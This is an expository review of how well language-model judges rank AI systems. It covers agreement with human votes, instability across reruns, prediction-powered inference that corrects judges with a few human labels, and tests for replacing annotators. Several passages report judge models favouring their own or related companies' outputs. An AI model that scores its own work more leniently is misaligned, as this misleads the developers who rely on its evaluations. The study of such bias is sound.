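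Where people preferred a system about 80% of the time, Llama-3.1-405B often preferred it over 90% of the time. If a judge with 67% agreement erred equally often whichever system people preferred, that 80% win rate would instead shrink to 60%. Part of the reason may be that much of the disagreement comes from people voting differently from one another, since a judge that always predicts the majority's choice disagrees with every minority voter. Gera and colleagues also suggest that judges may recognize strong systems by superficial signs. They call judges decisive when their win rates are more extreme than people's, and more decisive judges tended to rank systems better.

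### Close competitors

A judge can achieve a high rank correlation without being able to separate similar systems. Suppose 20 systems fall into four tiers of five, and a judge recognizes the tiers perfectly but guesses the order within each one. It gets all 150 pairs from different tiers right and, on average, half of the 40 pairs within tiers. Its expected tau is 150/190, or 0.79, and its expected Spearman's rho is 0.94. This rho is close to the figure that AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard offered as their justification, even though the judge cannot help anyone choose between two systems in the same tier.

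To test this, Gao and colleagues computed tau only for pairs of systems with similar Arena ratings, leaving out pairs that human votes could not separate. Agreement fell sharply for almost every judge. For GPT-4o on AlpacaEval's prompts, tau dropped by 0.25 when the ratings differed by no more than about 40 points. A 40-point gap means that people prefer the better system about 56% of the time. An even-handed judge that agrees with people 67% of the time would prefer the better system 52% of the time, and on 500 prompts it would rank that system first only about 81% of the time.

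Developers often face this task, for example when they compare two versions of their own model. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, shows that repeating the same evaluation can change a model's place on a crowded leaderboard. GPT-4.1 judged GPT-4.1 mini's answers against those of o3-mini on 500 prompts from Arena-Hard v2.0. Three runs with identical settings gave GPT-4.1 mini scores of 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100. Between two runs, the outcome (win, tie or loss) changed on an average of 21% of prompts. These changes mostly cancelled out, since 56 prompts moved towards GPT-4.1 mini between the first two runs and 49 moved away. But several rival models scored within about two points of it, so the three runs placed it 11th, 7th and 11th of 28.

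Changing the judge's instructions can move the score further. When Yorke had the judge give only a verdict, without reasoning, the score fell by 4.1 points. Ties rose from 18.5% of prompts to 43.5%, while few prompts switched from one winner to the other. The experiment had no human labels, so the reruns show only how stable the judge is.

*Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) directly compares a judge with people on answers from AI memory systems. The judge scored the answers on a 10-point scale, and people compared them without knowing which system wrote which. When the judge's scores differed by less than 2 points, people agreed with it on 11 of 22 comparisons. They agreed on 9 of 10 when the gap was 2 to 4 points, and on all 29 when it was larger. The samples are small, but a judge that does no better than guessing on close answers is little help in choosing between close systems.

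### Current judge models

The newest judge models do not reliably rank systems as people do. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) report a preregistered test in which five judge models compared responses from nine language models on 4,000 prompts. Each pair of responses came with an Arena visitor's vote from 2025. The judges saw each pair in both orders, and a change of verdict counted as a tie.

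| Judge model | Cohen's kappa with votes | Kendall's tau | Misordered model pairs (of 36) | Pairs where the judge never settled on the human winner (of 23) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 | 16 |

Han and Kim predicted a median tau above 0.8, but it was 0.67. Among pairs where human votes gave one model a win rate of at least 60%, the last column counts those where no sample size up to 100 verdicts reproduced the human winner at least 95% of the time.

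Haiku and Flash-Lite needed only 25 verdicts on 22 of those pairs, while eight of them took 50 or more human votes. A well-matched judge can therefore be less noisy than individual voters, as the decisive judges in *JuStRank* were. The other three judges would probably still get many pairs wrong with more verdicts.

The larger Claude models matched voters less well than the cheaper Haiku did. They may give more weight to correctness and less to presentation than Arena visitors do, but the experiment didn't test this. Luna ran with its reasoning switched off, so its poor result may not apply to normal use. Nine systems are too few for precise correlations.

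Developers without human labels often repeat a comparison with a second judge from another company. Han and Kim found this useful mainly for exposing a bad judge. On the 23 pairs with a clear human winner, Haiku and Flash-Lite each chose the right system 22 times and were wrong on the same pair. Luna reached a clear conclusion on 14 pairs and was right on 7. Requiring Luna to agree with Haiku left eight conclusions, of which seven were right. A majority vote of all five judges had a tau of 0.78, lower than that of either of the two best judges alone.

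High agreement between model judges is weak evidence that they agree with people. *Magis-Bench* (2026) reports that four judges ranked models almost identically on legal tasks for magistrates, with a Kendall's W of 0.984, where 1 means identical rankings. The paper interprets this as a sign that the judges respond to real differences in quality, but a shared bias would produce the same result.

Agreement with human rankings also depends on the subject. For marketing ideas, *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) found that model judges' rankings of language models usually had a Spearman correlation of 0.35 or less with human panels' rankings, and that changing the judge often changed the order.

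Another option is to train a preference model on votes. Arena, the company that runs Chatbot Arena, supplements its voting with a model that was trained on millions of votes and gives each response one score. Arena reports that this model predicts people's preferences 8–10% more accurately than judge models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

### Rankings by correct answers

People vote for style as well as substance, so a judge's ranking could match theirs without reflecting which systems give more correct answers. Remeli and Hardt tested this in *Correct Looks Better* (ICML 2026), using five benchmarks whose questions have known answers. Five judge models picked the better of two systems' answers to a question without seeing the correct answer. The researchers used Bradley–Terry scores to turn these choices into a ranking of 10 to 27 systems, then compared it with a ranking by accuracy. The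 reference labels came from automatically checking the systems' answers against the known ones.

Kendall's tau was above 0.79 on every benchmark. On four of the five, the judges put 6 to 9% of system pairs in the wrong order. Comparing answers was especially helpful for weak judges. On SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, a weak judge misordered 38% of system pairs when it marked each answer as correct or incorrect, but 20% when it compared answers.

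In about 60% of comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong, so correctness could not decide the winner. Judges then relied on superficial cues. Repetitive text, for instance, cut an answer's chance of winning from 81% to 29%, but it had no such effect when only one answer was correct. Even so, the comparisons that correctness could not decide gave a tau of 0.68 on their own, compared with 0.8 for all comparisons. Systems that answer more questions correctly evidently also tend to write in ways that judges like. Style is therefore a useful clue for ranking existing systems, but a developer could exploit it by improving a system's style without improving its accuracy.

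### When scores can identify the true order

Remeli and Hardt could check their rankings because they had the answers. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) analyses when judge scores alone can determine the true order. A central condition is constancy, which means a judge applies the same standard to every system. The paper shows that constancy is enough with two score levels, but not in general with three or more.

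The case of two levels takes one line of algebra. Suppose a share *p* of a system's answers is good. The judge approves good answers with probability *t* and bad ones with probability *f*. The system's approval rate is

$$pt + (1 - p)f = f + (t - f)\,p$$

If good answers are more likely to be approved than bad ones (*t* > *f*), a system with a higher share of good answers has a higher expected approval rate, so systems can be ranked correctly without knowing *t* or *f*. For example, with *t* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.3, systems with 60% and 50% good answers have expected approval rates of 60% and 55%.

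With three levels, the same scores can fit opposite rankings. Suppose bad, adequate and good answers are worth 0, 1 and 2 points. A judge gives system A 0 points on 45% of prompts and 2 on the rest, and gives system B 1 point on half the prompts and 2 on the other half.

| System | True average if the judge is accurate | True average if the judge gives 2 to half of all adequate answers |
|---|---|---|
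| A | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| B | 1.5 | 1.0 |

If the judge is accurate, B is better, but if it overrates half of all adequate answers, every answer from B is only adequate and A is better. In either case, the judge applies the same standard to both systems. More scores from the judge would not show which case is true, but human ratings of some adequate answers would.

### Judges that favour their own outputs

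Constancy fails if a judge is more lenient with its own answers, and then even two-level scores can rank systems in the wrong order. This tendency, called self-preference, is hard to measure because a judge may be right to prefer its own answers, so researchers need an outside standard such as human votes.

Han and Kim compared judges' scores with voters' scores, counting a win as 100 points and a tie as 50. Two Anthropic models, Opus and Sonnet, scored Anthropic's systems 10 and 7 points higher than voters did. Google's Flash-Lite scored Google's systems 16 points higher. But Haiku, another Anthropic model, also scored Google's systems higher, by 13 points, and scored Anthropic's 10 points lower. Voters themselves ranked Google's systems highly and put the three Anthropic systems last, so Haiku and Flash-Lite may have exaggerated the gaps between systems in the voters' scores, as decisive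 judges do. That would explain much of Flash-Lite's apparent self-preference.

That explanation cannot apply to Opus and Sonnet, which favoured systems that voters had ranked low. Both placed Claude Opus 4 fourth of nine, while voters placed it seventh. But Luna, an OpenAI model, scored Anthropic's systems 25 points higher than voters did, so a judge can also favour another company's systems.

Han and Kim also describe an analysis that the Arena team published in September 2026, in which twelve models judged 1,460 pairs of responses. Most of the models favoured their own responses and those of related models. Even when all twelve made the same choice, the voter agreed with them only 60.6% of the time. Some of that disagreement must come from noise in the votes.

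Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater ability did not reduce self-preference and sometimes increased it. However, self-preference doesn't always distort a ranking. Remeli and Hardt's rankings changed little when they corrected for it, and in *JuStRank* it appeared only with some ways of prompting a model.

Hiding who wrote an answer only partly reduces a judge model's preference for its own answers. Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, found that replacing a few words with synonyms reduced self-preference. Self-preference returned when they removed differences in style more thoroughly, which suggests that judges also respond to similarities in content.

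A developer can exclude comparisons that involve the judge's own company, but in Han and Kim's data this would have removed 31 to 63% of the sample. Li et al. (2026), in *Preference Leakage*, found that judges favour models trained on data generated by the judge or a related model. These models can come from other companies, so the exclusion would miss them, and a developer who doesn't know where a system's training data came from cannot tell which other comparisons to exclude.

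## Combining a few human labels with many model labels

A developer often cannot tell in advance which systems a judge model will favour, but can measure the favouritism by having people label a small random sample of the pairs. The developer can calculate the average difference between the judge's verdicts and people's choices on that sample, then subtract it from the judge's average over all the pairs. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference.

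### Correcting the judge's average

Suppose a judge compares systems A and B on *M* pairs of responses, and people label *n* of those pairs. Let *hᵢ* be 1 if people preferred A's response on pair *i* and 0 if they preferred B's, and let *mᵢ* be the same for the judge. The estimate of A's win rate with people is

$$\hat{w} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{\text{all pairs}} m_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{labelled pairs}} (h_i - m_i)$$

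For example, say the judge prefers A on 60% of 5,000 pairs. On the 200 pairs that people labelled, the judge prefers A 56% of the time and people prefer A 50% of the time. The judge overrates A by 6 points on those pairs, so the estimate is 60 − 6 = 54%.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that this kind of estimate is unbiased for samples of any size, meaning that it is right on average over many random samples. The correction is noisy, though, because it comes from only 200 pairs. If the judge and people often disagree, that noise can cancel out the benefit of having 5,000 verdicts. The usual remedy is to give the judge a weight λ between 0 and 1:

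$$\hat{w}_\lambda = \frac{\lambda}{M}\sum_{\text{all pairs}} m_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{labelled pairs}} (h_i - \lambda m_i)$$

A weight of 0 removes the judge's labels from the estimate, and a weight of 1 gives the original formula. The best weight is the covariance of *h* and *m* divided by the variance of *m*, which the developer can estimate from the labelled pairs. When people and the judge each prefer A about half the time, the best weight is roughly the correlation between *h* and *m*. With a correlation of 0.5, the estimate becomes 0.5 × 60 + (50 − 0.5 × 56) = 52%.

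Another way to get 52% is to start from the human figure of 50%. The judge chose A 4 points less often on the labelled pairs than on the whole set, which suggests that the labelled sample was unfavourable to A by chance. The weighted estimate adds half of that gap, or 2 points, to the human figure.

With the best weight, the standard error follows from a variance formula in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024). If *r* is the correlation and *w* is A's true win rate,

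$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{w(1-w)}{n}\left[1 - r^2\left(1 - \frac{n}{M}\right)\right]}$$

For a win rate near 50%, 200 human labels alone give a standard error of √(0.25/200), or 0.035. With a correlation of 0.5, the term in square brackets is 1 − 0.25 × 0.96 = 0.76, and the standard error falls to 0.031, the same as about 263 human labels alone would give (200/0.76). At full weight, the judge's 5,000 verdicts would have left the standard error at 0.035.

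### How many labels a judge can save

The gain depends mostly on the correlation. The table holds the number of human labels at 200 and the win rate near 50%, and assumes the judge also picks each system about half the time.

| Correlation | Agreement with people | Standard error, 5,000 verdicts | Equivalent human labels, 5,000 verdicts | Equivalent human labels, unlimited verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
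| 0.3 | 65% | 0.034 | 219 | 220 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.031 | 263 | 267 |
| 0.7 | 85% | 0.026 | 378 | 392 |
| 0.9 | 95% | 0.017 | 899 | 1,053 |

With unlimited verdicts, the judge multiplies the effective number of human labels by 1/(1 − *r*²). More verdicts soon stop helping, because the remaining error comes from the small human sample.

Current judges are often in the top rows of the table, where the correlation with human labels is low. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 agreed with 68.34% of human preferences between chatbot answers. If the judge and the humans each choose either option half the time, the correlation is 0.37, and even unlimited verdicts would help at most as much as 16% more human labels. The paper also describes classifiers trained to predict from the text where the judge will agree with people, so that less reliable verdicts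 can be filtered out.

Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can increase the effective number of human labels by more than a factor of 1/(1 − *r*²) when the labelled items are a random sample, the scores are yes or no, and the method treats the judge as a black box. They also show that *r*² is at most 0.5 if the judge agrees with the reference labels at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated system succeeds. Under those conditions, the judge can at most double the effective number of human labels.

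For example, if a system answers 90% of questions correctly, someone who marked every answer correct without reading it would be right 90% of the time, so a judge with 90% agreement does no better. As in the earlier kappa example, high agreement means little when one label is this common. The paper's formulas also imply a slightly tighter limit of twice the system's success rate, or 1.8 here.

The theorem rarely applies to win rates near 50%, since any judge better than guessing agrees with people more than half the time. The table still applies, and it shows that doubling the value of the labels requires about 85% agreement. On MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues found that GPT-4 came close to doubling the value of the expert reference labels for some of the six systems but didn't double it for any.

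On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with an answer key, the factor was often well below two. With yes-or-no verdicts, it exceeded two only when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts helped a little. The limit depends on how the judge compares with the system, so it still applies to newer, stronger judges when the systems they judge have improved just as much. Model labels can help more when checking an answer is easier than producing one. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the system, the limit rises from two to four.

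All of this assumes that people label a random sample of the items the judge scores. Suppose a judge overrates A only when its answers are long, and people label only short ones because those take less time. The measured difference between the judge's labels and the human labels would be zero, so the correction would leave the bias in place. A developer who labels a larger share of the hard pairs has to give those pairs less weight in the estimate.

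### A test on search results

*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) applied the method to search engines at Amazon. The study measured the relevance of search results, not preferences between AI responses. Its main measure was the share of a query's top four results that are relevant. People marked each result as relevant or not, while the judge gave it a probability of being relevant. Averaging over the four results put the human labels and the judge's probabilities on the same scale.

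On a public set of shopping searches, an estimate from 30 human-labelled queries had a standard error of 4.45 points. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's judgments on 60,000 queries reduced it to 3.50, the same reduction as having people label 18 or 19 more queries. The judgments cost $946, or about $50 for each human-labelled query they replaced. Judging only 3,000 queries worked almost as well and would have cost around $2.50 for each query replaced.

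Amazon also used the method to choose between three versions of a live search system, with 8,400 model judgments and 100 human labels that took experts two hours. The version the method ranked first raised daily sales by about 4% in a live test with customers.

This is encouraging, but it is one case, and a random guess would pick the best of three systems a third of the time. Divekar writes that the judge alone could not separate the versions because its bias inflated all their scores by similar amounts. But an equal bias would leave the gaps between versions unchanged, so removing it could not have separated them. Either the bias differed between versions or the corrected ranking came mostly from the human labels. Divekar compares the corrected ranking with the judge's own, but not with one from the 100 human labels alone.

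The labelled queries have to come from the same distribution as the judged ones. A correction measured in one season could be wrong in the next if customers start searching for different things.

### Keeping weak judges

Developers who have several judges often keep only the most accurate. In *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, Li argues for keeping nearly all of them and using the labelled pairs to learn how much to trust each one.

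A judge with accuracy *a* gets a weight of log(*a*/(1 − *a*)). This is 1.39 for an accuracy of 80%, 0.85 for 70%, 0 for 50% and −0.85 for 30%. Suppose the 80% judge picks response A, while the 70% and 30% judges pick B. The 30% judge is wrong so often that its vote for B counts as evidence for A. The total in favour of A is therefore 1.39 − 0.85 + 0.85 = 1.39, which means an 80% chance that A is better. This calculation assumes that the judges make their errors independently, which is unlikely for models from the same company. A final step, called calibration, uses the labelled pairs to fit a curve that converts the total into a probability.

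In theory, adding a judge can't worsen the best possible prediction, because that prediction could ignore the judge. But a developer with few labels may wrongly estimate how reliable each judge is. Li therefore compared full panels of 38 to 174 judges with the best few on four benchmarks. The reference labels were the benchmarks' own answers, not human votes. The score was the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability given to the right answer. Lower is better, and giving the right answer a probability of 0.5 every time scores 0.69.

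After calibration, the full panel beat the top five judges on all four benchmarks. On RewardBench 2, it scored 0.006 and the top five scored 0.013 (lower is better). Before calibration, the top five were better. On JudgeBench, for example, they were 79.3% accurate, compared with 73.9% for the full panel.

The calibrated results look too good, however. Calibration raised the full panel's accuracy on JudgeBench from 74% to 100%, although it only rescales a single total and hardly changes the order of the pairs. Nearly every pair probably had the same label in the data, perhaps because Li recorded verdicts as right or wrong instead of as A or B. The fitted curve could then score almost perfectly by always predicting that label. The calibrated probabilities fit this explanation, since they were all above 0.8. If the labels were evenly split, about half should be below 0.5.

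The theoretical argument for keeping weak judges still holds, but these experiments give it little support and don't test it on human votes. On six preference datasets, Li only tried giving less weight to comparisons that looked unreliable, for example because of the voter's English proficiency, and this did not help on any of them.

The method assumes the labelled pairs are a random sample of the set it will be used on. Li advises covering the full range of difficulty, because a curve fitted to easy pairs worked much worse on hard ones.

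### When a model may replace an annotator

Prediction-powered estimates need new human labels whenever the systems or prompts change. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, ask instead whether a model is good enough to take over an annotator's work. Their test needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 randomly chosen items. For tasks with categories, it works like this:

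1. Set one annotator aside.
2. For each item, find the share of the remaining annotators who gave the same label as the judge, and the share who gave the same label as the person set aside.
3. Calculate how often the judge's share is at least as high as the person's, and how often the person's is at least as high as the judge's. Equal shares count for both.
4. Test whether the judge's rate is significantly higher than the person's rate minus a margin ε.
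5. Repeat this for every annotator, and correct for running several tests.

The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators. The test compares both the judge and the person with the same remaining annotators, so it avoids measuring people against individuals while measuring the model against a majority.

The margin allows for the lower cost of a model. Calderon and colleagues use 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. Suppose that on 100 items the judge matches the other annotators better than the person does on 15, worse on 20 and equally well on 65. The judge then does at least as well as the person on 80% of items, and the person does at least as well as the judge on 85%. With a margin of 0.2, the judge passes, with a p-value of about 0.007. With a margin of 0.1, the p-value is about 0.2 and the judge fails. A judge can therefore pass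 while being somewhat worse than the people it replaces, and the choice of margin can decide the result.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. Nearly all the models passed on sentiment in restaurant reviews, but none passed on MT-Bench, the dataset closest to the usual work of a preference model. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o matched the remaining experts at least as well as the expert set aside did on 77% of items on average, but it beat none of the three experts in the test. This may be partly because there was too little data, as each expert had labelled only about 82 items and each item had only about two labels. Failing the test does not prove that a judge is worse than a person.

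Many preference datasets cannot meet the test's requirement that the same people label every item. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026) removes this requirement. Its version of the test repeatedly resamples the items, draws three human labels for each, and replaces one of the three with the model's label. It then compares Krippendorff's alpha with and without the replacement. The model passes if alpha falls by less than a set margin in at least 95% of the resamples. The margin is a tenth of the human disagreement (1 − alpha), so it is 0.072 when the alpha among people is 0.28.

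Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset, and in 95 when each judge used its best prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best and passed on 16 of 20 datasets with at least one prompt. One image dataset had known correct answers, which allowed a check on the test itself. Eight of the nine judge setups that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. About 100 items were often enough.

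Passing the test means little when the human annotators barely agree with one another. In simulations, a model that answered at random could pass once human alpha fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. Most of their datasets of preferences between AI outputs, such as images and speech, were below that level. The test also assumes that the items represent the work the model will take over and the annotators represent the people it will replace. If most annotators share the same taste, a model that follows the majority can pass while representing the minority's preferences poorly. With enough labels from each group, a developer can run the test separately for each group.

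Neither test checks whether a judge's errors favour one system over another, so a developer comparing two systems would still need human labels on a random sample of both systems' responses.
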